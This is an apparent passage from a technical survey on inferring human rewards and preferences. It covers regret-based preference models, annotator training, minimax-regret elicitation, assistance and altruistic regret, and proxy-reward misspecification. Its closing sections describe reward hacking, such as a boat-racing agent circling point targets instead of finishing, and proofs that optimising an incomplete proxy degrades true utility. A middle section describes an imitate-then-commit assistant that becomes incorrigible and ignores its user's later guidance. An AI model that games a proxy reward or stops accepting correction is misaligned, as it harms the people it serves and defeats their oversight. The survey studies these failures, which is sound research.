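Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model identifies the reward in a useful sense. If people's answers follow the model, and the data cover every pair of stretches infinitely often, then any reward function that fits best has the same optimal policies as the true one. They show that partial return fails this test in three situations:

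- People answer without any random error, as in the gamble.
- Episodes can differ in length. Adding 2 to every reward in the robot's task doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but each step then earns 1 instead of losing 1, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal.
- Each stretch is a single step. The comparisons then contain no information about the discount factor. The best-known systems that fine-tune language models on human preferences use stretches of this length.

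The theorem doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that the observer knows how people turn rewards into answers. It also assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is less likely where they lack expertise.

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van crosses a grid to a destination while collecting coins and avoiding sheep. They taught participants the rewards, in dollars, and then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these better than partial return did, but neither predicted individual answers well. The cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of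 about 57%, and partial return about 54%.

The difference was clearer when Knox and colleagues used the preferences to learn a reward function and then computed the best policy for it. With roughly 180 preferences or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With about 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. Partial return had an advantage in this test, since the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than choosing at random. But all the participants had learned the same stated reward function, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge by an objective of their own.

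### Training people to fit the model

If the human model doesn't fit people, one can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Using the same van game, they tried to move people towards either the partial return model or the regret model in three ways. Some participants saw each route's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to work it out themselves, with practice and feedback. A third group answered a reworded question, with "Which path do you prefer?" replaced by either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

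The table gives the share of answers that an error-free version of each model predicted correctly, first for the control group and then for the treatment group.

| Treatment | Partial return: control | Partial return: treated | Regret: control | Regret: treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the figure on screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach people to calculate it | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
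| Teach it, then change to a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing participants the figure had a large effect on their agreement with both models, but this is possible only when the reward function is already known. Teaching raised agreement with partial return by 22 percentage points and with regret by 7. The gain for regret was smaller partly because untreated people were already closer to that model. The training in partial return carried over to a new spaceship game with different rewards, but the training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains this, because participants taught regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves less able to calculate regret. Rewording the question increased agreement only with partial return.

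The first treatment had about 40 people in each group, but the other treatments had only nine or ten per group. The significance tests count individual answers, and each person gave up to 50, so the results look more certain than groups of this size can support.

One objection is that training changes what the answers measure. A person following a rule reports the answer the rule gives, which may not be what she thinks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave the reward function alone and change only how people express it. This is plausible in their game, where the reward was a published score. An annotator who judges essays or medical advice has no such score, and may be working out what she values as she compares the answers. Training her to follow a rule could then replace the judgement the engineers wanted to learn.

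Some of the study's results support this worry. The researchers asked the trained participants how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, so people in the partial-return group learned to apply a rule that many of them had doubts about. The reward functions learned from that group's answers also led to good driving less often than those learned from the untreated group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return.

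Untrained people's answers aren't a pure measurement of preference either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators changed their answers when they believed that a system would learn from them, and they argue that such answers are closer to survey responses than to readings of a fixed preference. The wording of the question also affects answers, though not always as intended. In a version of the game with random teleports, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to direct attention to what a route led to. The answers moved significantly towards the regret model, which a different question was meant to encourage.

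### Watching someone who is still learning

All these models assume that the person already knows her own tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study the film viewer who is still learning what she likes. An observer sees only her choices and estimates her reward function after each one. In the simplest version, she chooses repeatedly from the same options, each worth between 0 and 1 to her, and her total regret after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$. She is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average regret approaches zero as $T$ grows.

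The observer can find her best option by assuming that she wants whatever she chose last. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 to her and everything else 0.4. She tries a comedy, then a documentary, and watches thrillers from then on, so her total regret is 1.2. A recommender that follows this rule starts with an arbitrary guess, then repeats each of her choices one step later. It loses at most 0.6 on the guess and 1.2 by repeating her two mistakes. In general, acting on the observer's estimates loses a total reward of at most $1 + f(T)$, where the 1 covers the first guess. With several states, the observer needs one guess for each, so the bound becomes the number of states plus $f(T)$.

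The observer can't recover the sizes of the rewards from the human's choices. Suppose a recommender observes a viewer who has two genres to choose from and only ever watches thrillers. Thrillers may be worth 1 to her and comedies 0, or both may be worth 0.5. She has no regret in either case, and her behaviour is identical. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart in straight-line distance, so any estimate is at least 0.35 away from one of them. That error may persist however long the recommender watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method avoids this for every viewer whose regret vanishes. If the thrillers run out, the recommender can't tell whether comedies are worth anything to her.

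A Boltzmann-rational learner gives more away. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that she chooses according to her current estimate of the rewards, with a fixed β, and that this estimate approaches the truth. She goes on choosing the worse options now and then, and how often she does so shows how much worse they are. The observer counts her choices and takes logarithms:

$$\hat r(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln p(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} \ln p(a')\right)$$

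Here $p(a)$ is the share of her choices that went to option $a$, and $n$ is the number of options. The second term makes the estimates add up to zero, because a constant added to every reward can't be inferred from her choices. If she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The recommender can now treat a comedy as the next best option and a documentary as much worse.

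The human's early, misinformed choices remain in the count, but they matter less as the count grows. If the total error in her estimates grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's total error grows faster only by a logarithmic factor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the observer can also match her choice probabilities at a similar rate.

The observer learns the sizes of the rewards from the viewer's mistakes, but a viewer with vanishing regret eventually stops making them. A Boltzmann-rational viewer with a fixed β keeps making them, unless she values all the options equally, so her average regret doesn't vanish. The observer also needs to know β, and the mistakes must follow the Boltzmann formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people have limits the formula doesn't capture, since it requires the viewer to end up with a perfect estimate of her own rewards.

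### Small errors in the human model

A step in the proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows how sensitive the inferred reward is to such departures from the formula. Suppose the person's actual choice probabilities differ from the Boltzmann ones by at most δ. Then the inferred rewards, scaled to the same sum, are off by at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{\beta\kappa}$$

where κ is the smallest probability of any option under either set of probabilities. The distortion can therefore be large when there is something that the person almost never chooses.

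If an inattentive cook picks up the wrong ingredient one percentage point more often than the formula predicts, the error hardly matters when the choice is between two ordinary soups, but it makes the assistant badly underestimate a danger. Suppose β is 1 and the formula gives onions and tomatoes a probability of 50% each. If slips raise the figure for onions to 51%, the inferred difference in reward moves from 0 to 0.04. Now suppose the alternative to onions is an ingredient she is allergic to, and the formula gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to a difference of 9.2. If inattention adds one slip in a hundred, the inferred difference falls to about 4.6, half its true size.

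A wrong value of β does less harm. If β is 1 and the observer assumes 1.1, every inferred reward difference shrinks by about 9%, but the ranking of the options stays the same.

Using the wrong kind of model can be harmless or ruinous, depending on details the data don't determine. Suppose people judge the robot's clips by regret, but the engineer assumes partial return. The engineer then mistakes regret for lost reward and learns a reward of 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. A robot that maximises this reward still goes to the goal. But rewards of 3 and 1 fit the comparisons just as well, since each is higher by the same constant, 3. With these rewards, the robot collects more reward the longer it stays away from the goal, so it never arrives. Knox and colleagues report that partial return performed catastrophically in tasks of this type, with both simulated and human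 preferences, until they added a workaround for the undetermined constant.

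## Measuring regret when the partner's payoffs are private

An assistant that infers a single reward function from someone's choices can make serious mistakes if its model of that person is slightly wrong. It could instead keep every reward function that fits what it knows and choose a policy whose regret is small under all of them. Other research uses regret to judge how well a human and an assistant learn to work together. Both approaches need someone to supply the human's payoffs, and the usefulness of the guarantee depends largely on who supplies them.

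### Asking questions until the worst regret is small

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a user who can't write down a full reward function but can answer questions about it. They extend minimax regret from a single choice to policies that act over many steps. Let $f(s,a)$ be the expected number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The policy's expected return is then $r \cdot f$, the sum of $r(s,a)\,f(s,a)$ over all states and actions. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the user might have, the minimax regret is

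$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\max_{g}\;\bigl[\,r \cdot g - r \cdot f\,\bigr]$$

Here $g$ is the best policy for the reward function $r$, so the bracket is the regret of $f$ if the user's reward is $r$. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) describes the problem as a game in which the agent picks $f$ and an adversary picks $r$ to make the regret as large as possible. If the largest regret is 4, no other policy could have earned more than 4 above what $f$ earns, whichever reward function in the set is the true one.

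The adversary has to choose one reward function for the whole episode, because the user has only one. This rules out the usual method of solving the problem backwards one step at a time, which would let the adversary change the reward at every step. Regan and Boutilier find the best policy against a short list of reward functions, search for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret, and add it to the list. They repeat this until the search finds no reward function that causes more regret than those already on the list. The exact search is feasible only for small problems, but an approximation kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%.

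The assistant shrinks the set by asking yes-or-no questions of the form "Is this action worth at least $b$ to you?", where $b$ is the midpoint of the remaining range. In the kitchen, suppose the assistant knows only that each soup is worth between 0 and 10 to the human and that waiting is worth 6.

| Latest answer | Onion soup | Tomato soup | Minimax-regret policy | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
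| None yet | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | Wait | 4 |
| Onion is worth at least 5 | 5 to 10 | 0 to 10 | Onion 67%, tomato 33% | 3.3 |
| Tomato is worth less than 5 | 5 to 10 | 0 to 5 | Onion 80%, wait 20% | 0.8 |
| Onion is worth at least 7.5 | 7.5 to 10 | 0 to 5 | Onion | 0 |

After three answers the assistant can be certain that onion soup is best, although it still doesn't know exactly what either soup is worth. The middle two rows show that an assistant minimising its maximum regret can do better by randomising, which never helps an assistant that maximises expected reward. After the first answer, waiting could fall short by 4, but the average shortfall is at most about 3.3 if the assistant makes onion soup two times in three and tomato soup otherwise. After the second, always making onion soup could fall short by 1, if onion soup is worth 5 and waiting would have earned 6. Waiting one time in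 five reduces the largest possible average shortfall to 0.8.

The order of the questions matters more in larger problems. A simple rule is to ask about the action with the widest range. After the second answer, both soups have a range of 5, so they tie under this rule. Regan and Boutilier's better rule multiplies each range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's best policy, would take that action. Neither policy would now make tomato soup, so the assistant asks about onion.

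They tested the rules on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. With the better rule, the assistant could prove that it had an optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50, though it needed more questions to prove this. The better rule left the ranges at 68% of their original total width, while the simple rule cut them to 16%, mostly by asking about rewards that made little difference to the choice of policy. In a larger problem, allocating computing resources between two servers, the better rule asked about only 12% of the 900 rewards and reduced the regret almost to zero within 200 questions. Assistants that maximised worst-case reward needed more questions and ended up with worse policies.

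A program answered all these questions without error, using a known reward function. A person might find it hard to say whether onion soup is worth at least 5, so Regan and Boutilier suggest asking her to choose between the soup for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If those outcomes are worth 10 and 0, she should prefer the soup to an even chance of either exactly when the soup is worth more than 5. But this works only if she values a gamble at the average of its prizes. The answers of the host who likes a coin toss because it is fair to both guests would mislead the assistant.

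The method also can't recover from a wrong answer, which permanently removes the true reward function from the set. The assistant may then report zero regret for a policy the human dislikes. Regan and Boutilier leave such errors to future work. If the human isn't sure of an answer, they suggest treating the action as worth about $b$, which is reasonable if she is close to indifferent. But if she is unsure because she can't rank the options, the assistant still records an almost exact value for her.

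They also warn that people confuse the immediate reward of an action with the value of what it leads to. If the cook is asked how much she values fetching an onion, she may include the value of the soup she will make with it, and the assistant would then count that value twice.

### Regret when a reward model may be wrong

Training a language model involves scoring huge numbers of answers, so asking a person about them is too slow and an algorithm does the scoring. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore build the set of possible rewards around the scores of a reward model. For each prompt, they assume the true scores differ from the reward model's by a total of at most $\delta$, and they choose the answer probabilities that minimize worst-case regret. Minimax-regret problems are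 often intractable, but this one splits into a separate problem for each prompt, each with a simple solution.

Suppose a reward model scores onion soup 7 and tomato soup 3. If $\delta$ is 4 or less, no permitted error makes tomato soup better, so the assistant always makes onion soup. For a larger $\delta$, it makes onion soup with probability

$$\frac{\delta + 4}{2\delta}$$

where 4 is the difference between the two scores. With $\delta = 10$ this is 70%, and the regret is at most 4.2. An assistant that maximised its worst-case reward over the same set would choose each soup half the time for any $\delta$ above 4, however the model ranked them. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason why regret leads to less pessimistic policies, since it still uses the model's ranking.

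In their experiment, a separate reward model stood in for human judgement and scored the trained language models. Their method reached a peak score of 1.43, against 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard algorithms, GRPO and PPO, and 0.79 for maximising worst-case reward. The method doesn't require anyone to answer questions about payoffs, but the engineer has to choose $\delta$, and the guarantee holds only if the reward model's error is at most $\delta$.

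### Learning a convention together

In an assistance game, the human and the assistant both act and may both be learning, whereas minimax regret treats the human as someone who answers questions and then leaves the assistant to act. Suppose the human wanted onion soup on 70 of 100 evenings and tomato soup on the other 30, and the right soup earns 10. She always fetched an onion and the assistant always made onion soup, so together they earned 700. Neither could have earned more by changing alone, because the assistant couldn't tell the evenings apart and would have made onion soup whatever she fetched. Both therefore have an external regret of zero, although they could have earned 1,000 if she had fetched a tomato when she wanted tomato soup and the assistant had responded to it.

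Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define assistance regret to count this loss. In round $t$, the human sees her preference $\theta_t$ and acts, and then the assistant replies. A human policy $\pi_H$ gives an action for each preference, and an assistant policy $\pi_A$ gives a reply to each human action. For a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the assistance regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{t}, \pi_A^{t}; \theta_t)$$

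where $\pi_H^t$ and $\pi_A^t$ are the policies they actually used in round $t$. With $\alpha = 1$ the couple in the kitchen have an assistance regret of 300.

Finding the best pair is hard because there are so many. With $N$ preferences, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, there are $M_H^N \cdot M_A^{M_H}$ pairs. Two soups and two ingredients give only 16, but ten soups and three ingredients give about 59 million.

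Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify this by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs an action the human can take with the assistant's reply, and she picks the best item for her current preference. Adding an item never lowers the menu's value, but it adds less when the menu already has more items. Functions with this second property are called submodular, and fast algorithms can find menus with at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best menu's value.

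To see where the 63% comes from, suppose the human can give $k$ signals and some menu of $k$ dishes would satisfy all her moods. If we build a menu by repeatedly adding the dish that satisfies the most of the still unsatisfied moods, each new dish satisfies at least $1/k$ of them. The unsatisfied share after $k$ dishes is therefore at most $(1-1/k)^k$, which is never more than $1/e$, or about 37%.

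Doing better in general would mean solving the well-known hard problem of choosing $k$ sets that together cover as many elements as possible. If she has three signals and the assistant knows fifty dishes, the best convention assigns the signals to the three dishes that together satisfy the most moods, so finding it is an instance of this problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that an efficient learning algorithm can't guarantee a larger fraction than $1-1/e$ unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms can solve many problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. More precisely, for any larger fraction, either the regret grows almost as fast as $T$ or the bound grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the game.

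This guarantee is weak in the kitchen example. Over 100 evenings it ensures at most about 632 of the possible 1,000, less than the 700 the assistant would earn by always making onion soup. But it holds even in the worst case for games of any size, and in a game with 16 pairs one can check them all.

### Planning, switching and catching up

The human and the assistant must also reach the same convention without a shared plan. In the algorithm of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human uses her past preferences to work out a good pair of policies, as if she controlled both, and then plays her own part. The assistant, which doesn't know her plan, runs a separate learning algorithm for each action she might take and uses the rewards to learn which reply works best after that action.

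The total assistance regret is then, apart from a small term for bad luck, at most the sum of two parts:

- the regret of the human's joint plan, which she would have even if the assistant followed it perfectly
- the assistant's tracking regret, which compares it with the best sequence of policies that may change as often as the plan does

Each time the human changes her plan, the assistant has to learn its part again, so she should change it rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly. The planning algorithm makes some of its choices at random, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have it reuse the same random numbers in every round so that randomness alone doesn't change the plan.

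The planning regret and the number of plan changes both grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. A good assistant facing $p$ changes has tracking regret on the order of $\sqrt{Tp}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ when $p = \sqrt{T}$. If the human and the assistant have agreed on a code beforehand, the human can encode each new policy in a short string of actions, and the assistant follows it at once instead of experimenting. This lowers the total regret to about $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the regret over 10,000 rounds is on the order of 1,000 without a code and 100 with one.

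The human's part seems unrealistic for a person, who would have to remember all her past preferences and run an optimisation algorithm on them. For the faster rate, she would also have to memorise a code. The assistant's part is much more realistic, since it needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives, and it can use any algorithm with the best possible tracking regret.

But the main difficulty is obtaining those rewards. The assistant sees the reward for every round, though not what a different reply would have earned. In the original assistance game, its policy couldn't depend on the reward. Here the human has to score every dinner on the same scale. This may be feasible for meals, but someone who asks for help with an essay or a piece of software may not know for months how good the help was. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't consider missing or mistaken scores.

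The guarantee also allows the human's preferences to change in any way, as long as they don't change in response to play. Suppose instead that there are three soups and only two possible signals, and that an adversary chooses which soup the human wants each evening after seeing all previous play. Since the human and the assistant choose their policies separately, there is always some soup that they get right at most half the time, and the adversary picks it. In hindsight, the best pair of policies would have got at least two thirds of the evenings right, by leaving out the soup she wanted least often. If the right soup earns 1, the average regret is therefore at least 1/6 an evening, however long they play.

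A person whose taste in films changes with the recommendations she gets isn't trying to defeat the recommender, so her regret might be much lower. But the theorem shows that some assumption about how tastes respond is necessary.

### Partners with payoffs of their own

Assistance regret requires both players to have the same reward. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) instead gives each player a separate table of payoffs, called a type, which the other player can't see. The two play the same game for $T$ rounds. The example in the table shows why this setting requires a new measure of regret. The first number in each cell is the assistant's payoff and the second is the partner's.

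| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant plays A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B could be two places where a pair of cooks keep the spices. The cooks work well together only if they use the same place, and A is closer to the stove. If they both use B for 100 rounds, neither has any external regret, since switching to A while the other stayed at B would have earned nothing. Yet each would have earned 2 a round instead of 1 if both had used A.

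The outcomes (A,A) and (B,B) are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing alone. Only (A,A) is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in the sense that Loftin and colleagues use, because no other equilibrium is better for both. They define the assistant's altruistic regret as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\,u^*(\theta) - u(a_t, b_t; \theta)\,\bigr]$$

where $u$ is the partner's payoff, θ is the partner's type, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two players' actions, and $u^*$ is what the partner would get in a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. If there are several, $u^*$ is the payoff in the one that is worst for the partner. After 100 rounds of (B,B) the altruistic regret is 100.

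An assistant can have no altruistic regret without acting altruistically. Suppose that (A,A) gives the assistant 1 and the partner 2, while (B,B) gives the assistant 2 and the partner 1. Both are Pareto-optimal equilibria, so $u^*$ is 1. An assistant that always insists on B has no altruistic regret, although it has chosen the outcome it prefers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, so two players who always defect also have no altruistic regret, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

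Calculating altruistic regret requires knowing the partner's payoffs. The assistant doesn't know them, so it has to keep this regret low without being able to measure it. This is possible only if people's behaviour follows some pattern.

### Populations that already cooperate

Loftin and colleagues assume that the assistant will meet people from a population whose members already work well together. Each member must be consistent, meaning that with high probability their average external regret is at most a small number $\varepsilon$, whatever their partner does. Any two members must also be compatible, meaning that when they play together, with high probability each earns an average payoff per round within $\varepsilon$ of what some Pareto-optimal equilibrium would give them. A population that meets both conditions is called "socially intelligent".

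Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) introduced the model in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, where both players know the payoffs. They doubted that most people would follow a no-regret algorithm and offered a weaker condition, under which a person only has to do about as well as someone who always plays the best reply to the partner's average behaviour so far. The later results for private payoffs return to the stronger condition, an assumption that two of the same researchers had called unlikely.

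Consistency isn't enough, because two no-regret learners can settle on a poor outcome such as (B,B). Records of a population that always does this contain no examples of anything better. If the assistant knew its partner's payoffs, it could play A until the partner followed, but the payoffs are private, and learners who only want to avoid regret have no reason to reveal them.

Compatibility isn't enough either. Suppose that members of the population use their first $k$ moves as a handshake, which tells each of them the other's type, and then play a good equilibrium. If the assistant makes one wrong move, its partner may punish it for the rest of the game, because nothing requires the partner to act in its own interest. So the assistant has to copy the handshake perfectly. If each player has $N$ actions, there are $N^{2k}$ possible handshakes, and Loftin and colleagues show that the number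 of distinct examples the assistant needs grows at least that fast. With three actions, there are 6,561 possible handshakes for four moves and about 43 million for eight.

Even with both conditions, the assistant still has to learn the handshake. If it has seen 3,000 of the 6,561 handshakes, and each is equally likely, it fails about 54% of the time, and in the worst case it then has the largest possible altruistic regret. No assistant can cooperate immediately with every such population, because for any population there could be another that behaves the same way except that it begins with a different handshake. The advantage of both conditions is that the assistant no longer has to imitate anyone after the opening moves.

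### Imitating, then committing

Loftin and colleagues use this in a strategy they call imitate-then-commit. The assistant has records of $K$ earlier games between members of the population. It proceeds as follows:

1. From the records, it works out how often a member of a given type takes each action after each history of play.
2. For the first $\tilde T$ rounds, it plays as such a member would.
3. It picks one of those rounds at random and notes what the partner did in it. It then looks at all the opening rounds in which the partner took that action, and works out how often it took each of its own actions in them.
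4. It plays its own actions with those frequencies for the rest of the game, however the partner responds.

Suppose that in the first 20 of 100 rounds, the assistant and its partner played (A,A) 18 times and (B,B) twice. The assistant then commits to one action for the remaining 80 rounds, choosing A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A consistent partner soon learns to match it. From then on, the partner's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 a round, the same as its average over the first 20 rounds.

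This holds in general, because the partner could always keep replying as before and will change only to do better. If the opening went well for the partner, the rest of the game will too, apart from small learning errors. The assistant's calculation doesn't use the partner's payoffs. That is also why it may commit to B, since it can't tell from the record of who played what that A is better.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, and with both conditions holding except with probability $\delta$, Loftin and colleagues prove that the expected altruistic regret per round is at most

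$$2\delta + \delta(K) + \left(2\,\frac{T-\tilde T}{T} + 1\right)\varepsilon$$

The term $\delta(K)$ is the error from imperfect imitation, and it is at most

$$\frac{N^{2(\tilde T+1)}\,|\Theta|\,\tilde T^2 \log K}{K}$$

where $|\Theta|$ is the number of types. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the opening, $\tilde T$, but not with the length of the whole game. If the assistant imitated a person throughout, the exponent would contain $T$ instead.

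The formula still requires a very large amount of data. In a game of 1,000 rounds with two actions, two types, an opening of five rounds, $\delta$ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, it takes about 74 million recorded games to bring the imitation error down to 0.05, and the regret is then at most about 0.22 a round. Real learning might need much less data than this worst case. But each extra round of imitation multiplies the requirement by more than four, and a shorter opening gives people less time to reach a good outcome. A handshake that wasted even one of the five opening rounds would lose an average of 0.2 a round over the opening, which is more than the assumed ε.

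The records must also be labelled with each person's type, which is their table of payoffs. Somebody therefore has to know what the people in the records wanted, so the original difficulty returns at the training stage. A rough substitute, such as a person's job, could serve as the label, but people with the same job can want different things. The assistant would then learn a mixture of their openings that might not match anyone's.

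### Does committing coerce the human?

Loftin and colleagues write that the assistant tries to "coerce" its partner. After the opening, it stops responding to the human, who has to adapt to it. In the spice example, one partner in ten ends up with an assistant that uses B for 80 rounds, whatever they do. The guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't show their loss. An assistant that has committed is incorrigible by design, in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's sense of the word.

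With this approach, the partner can expect to do about as well as people in the population do with each other, and a predictable assistant is easier to work with. Both advantages hold only while the opening remains a good guide to what the partner wants. If her preferences change in round 50, the assistant carries on as before. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that types stay fixed throughout the game.

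The strategy is also more convincing as a proof than as a design. It shows that an assistant doesn't have to imitate people for the whole interaction. A less rigid assistant might use this fact by, for example, committing only for a while and then watching again. Loftin and colleagues don't analyse such variants, and their proof relies on the partner facing a fixed strategy for the rest of the game.

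### Conversations that last for weeks

Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, apply the same theory to assistants based on language models. They imagine Alice, who leads a software team and spends several weeks teaching an assistant to be considerate to her colleagues. Under pressure it still sends terse messages, and it gives tasks to people who have explained why they can't take them on. Her colleagues stop mentioning their constraints, the assistant doesn't ask about them, and Alice eventually abandons it.

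An assistant trained to imitate conversations between colleagues could fail in this way even if it imitates them quite well. A small mistake makes people treat it differently, for example by withholding information, and the training data may contain no conversations where colleagues do that. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that imitation, including the usual fine-tuning on recorded conversations, may be the wrong objective, and suggest training assistants for low altruistic regret instead. A person's type is then how they like to work with others, and the conventions of their profession replace the handshake.

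The paper repeats the earlier bound and reports no experiments. The bound treats every possible history as a separate case, which is infeasible for conversation. Even if each person could choose from only 50 messages, an opening of five rounds would make the factor $N^{2(\tilde T+1)}$ about $2 \times 10^{20}$. A language model can generalise from one conversation to similar ones, but the theorem does not cover how well it would do so.

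The imitate-then-commit strategy is also a poor answer to Alice's complaint that she gave the assistant guidance for weeks and it didn't change. An assistant that first imitated a good colleague and then committed to a fixed way of working would ignore her later guidance too.

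## Optimising a reward that leaves part of the objective out

The methods for dealing with private payoffs assume that the human's true reward function is one of those the assistant considers. This assumption fails if a designer writes down only some of what the human cares about. The assistant then optimises a proxy reward in place of the full objective, which may worsen whatever the designer left out. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to circle a few targets that gave points and never finished the race.

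### Taste without hygiene

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and whose utility rises with each of them. The attributes share a limited resource, so past some point, increasing one reduces another. The designer gives the assistant a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the assistant keeps raising the proxy as far as it can.

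Take a kitchen with two attributes, taste $x$ and hygiene $y$. Zero stands for an ordinary kitchen, so either score can be negative. The assistant's time limits $x + y$ to 4, and the human's utility is

$$U(x,y) = 10 - 2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$$

Each extra point of taste adds half as much utility as the one before, and each lost point of hygiene subtracts twice as much as the one before. The designer rewards only taste, so the assistant moves down the table.

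| Taste (the proxy) | Hygiene | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 5.98 |
| 8 | −4 | −6.00 |

Whether utility rises at first depends on sensitivity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's term for the utility gained from a little more of an attribute per unit of the resource it uses. At the start, taste is 16 times as sensitive as hygiene, so moving time from cleaning to cooking raises utility. Their sensitivities are equal at (2, 2), and after that each further point of taste lowers utility. If the assistant had started with taste at 3 and hygiene at 1, utility would have fallen immediately.

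Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the designer omits, under two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the attainable states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The kitchen meets this condition because the sensitivity of each attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. If utility were simply $x + y$, it would be 4 in every row of the table and the proxy would do no harm.
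- An omitted attribute can fall far enough. If hygiene can't go below 0, the assistant stops at a utility of 8.94, exactly where it began. If hygiene can fall to −10, taste reaches 14 and utility is about −1,014.

The result holds for any learning algorithm that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum. In another example, people care equally about a recommender's advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than community well-being. Utility rises, levels off and then drops below its starting point, and this happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

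The model assumes that every attribute competes for the same resource and that the assistant has enough influence to reduce the omitted ones. A recipe program that can't affect hygiene would do no damage by ignoring it. The danger therefore grows with the assistant's influence, even if its reward stays the same.

### When a simpler reward is safe

A designer might hope to find a simplified reward that never leads the assistant astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

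$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the score and worsens the outcome.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders, so leaving out the kitchen looks safe.

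The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic every day earns 1 a day under the proxy and is worth 1 a day to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days in ten earns an average of 0.9 a day under the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same return.

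This happens because return is a sum of action frequencies weighted by the rewards. If those frequencies can vary continuously and the two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't prevent this, because both restrictions still allow small changes in every direction.

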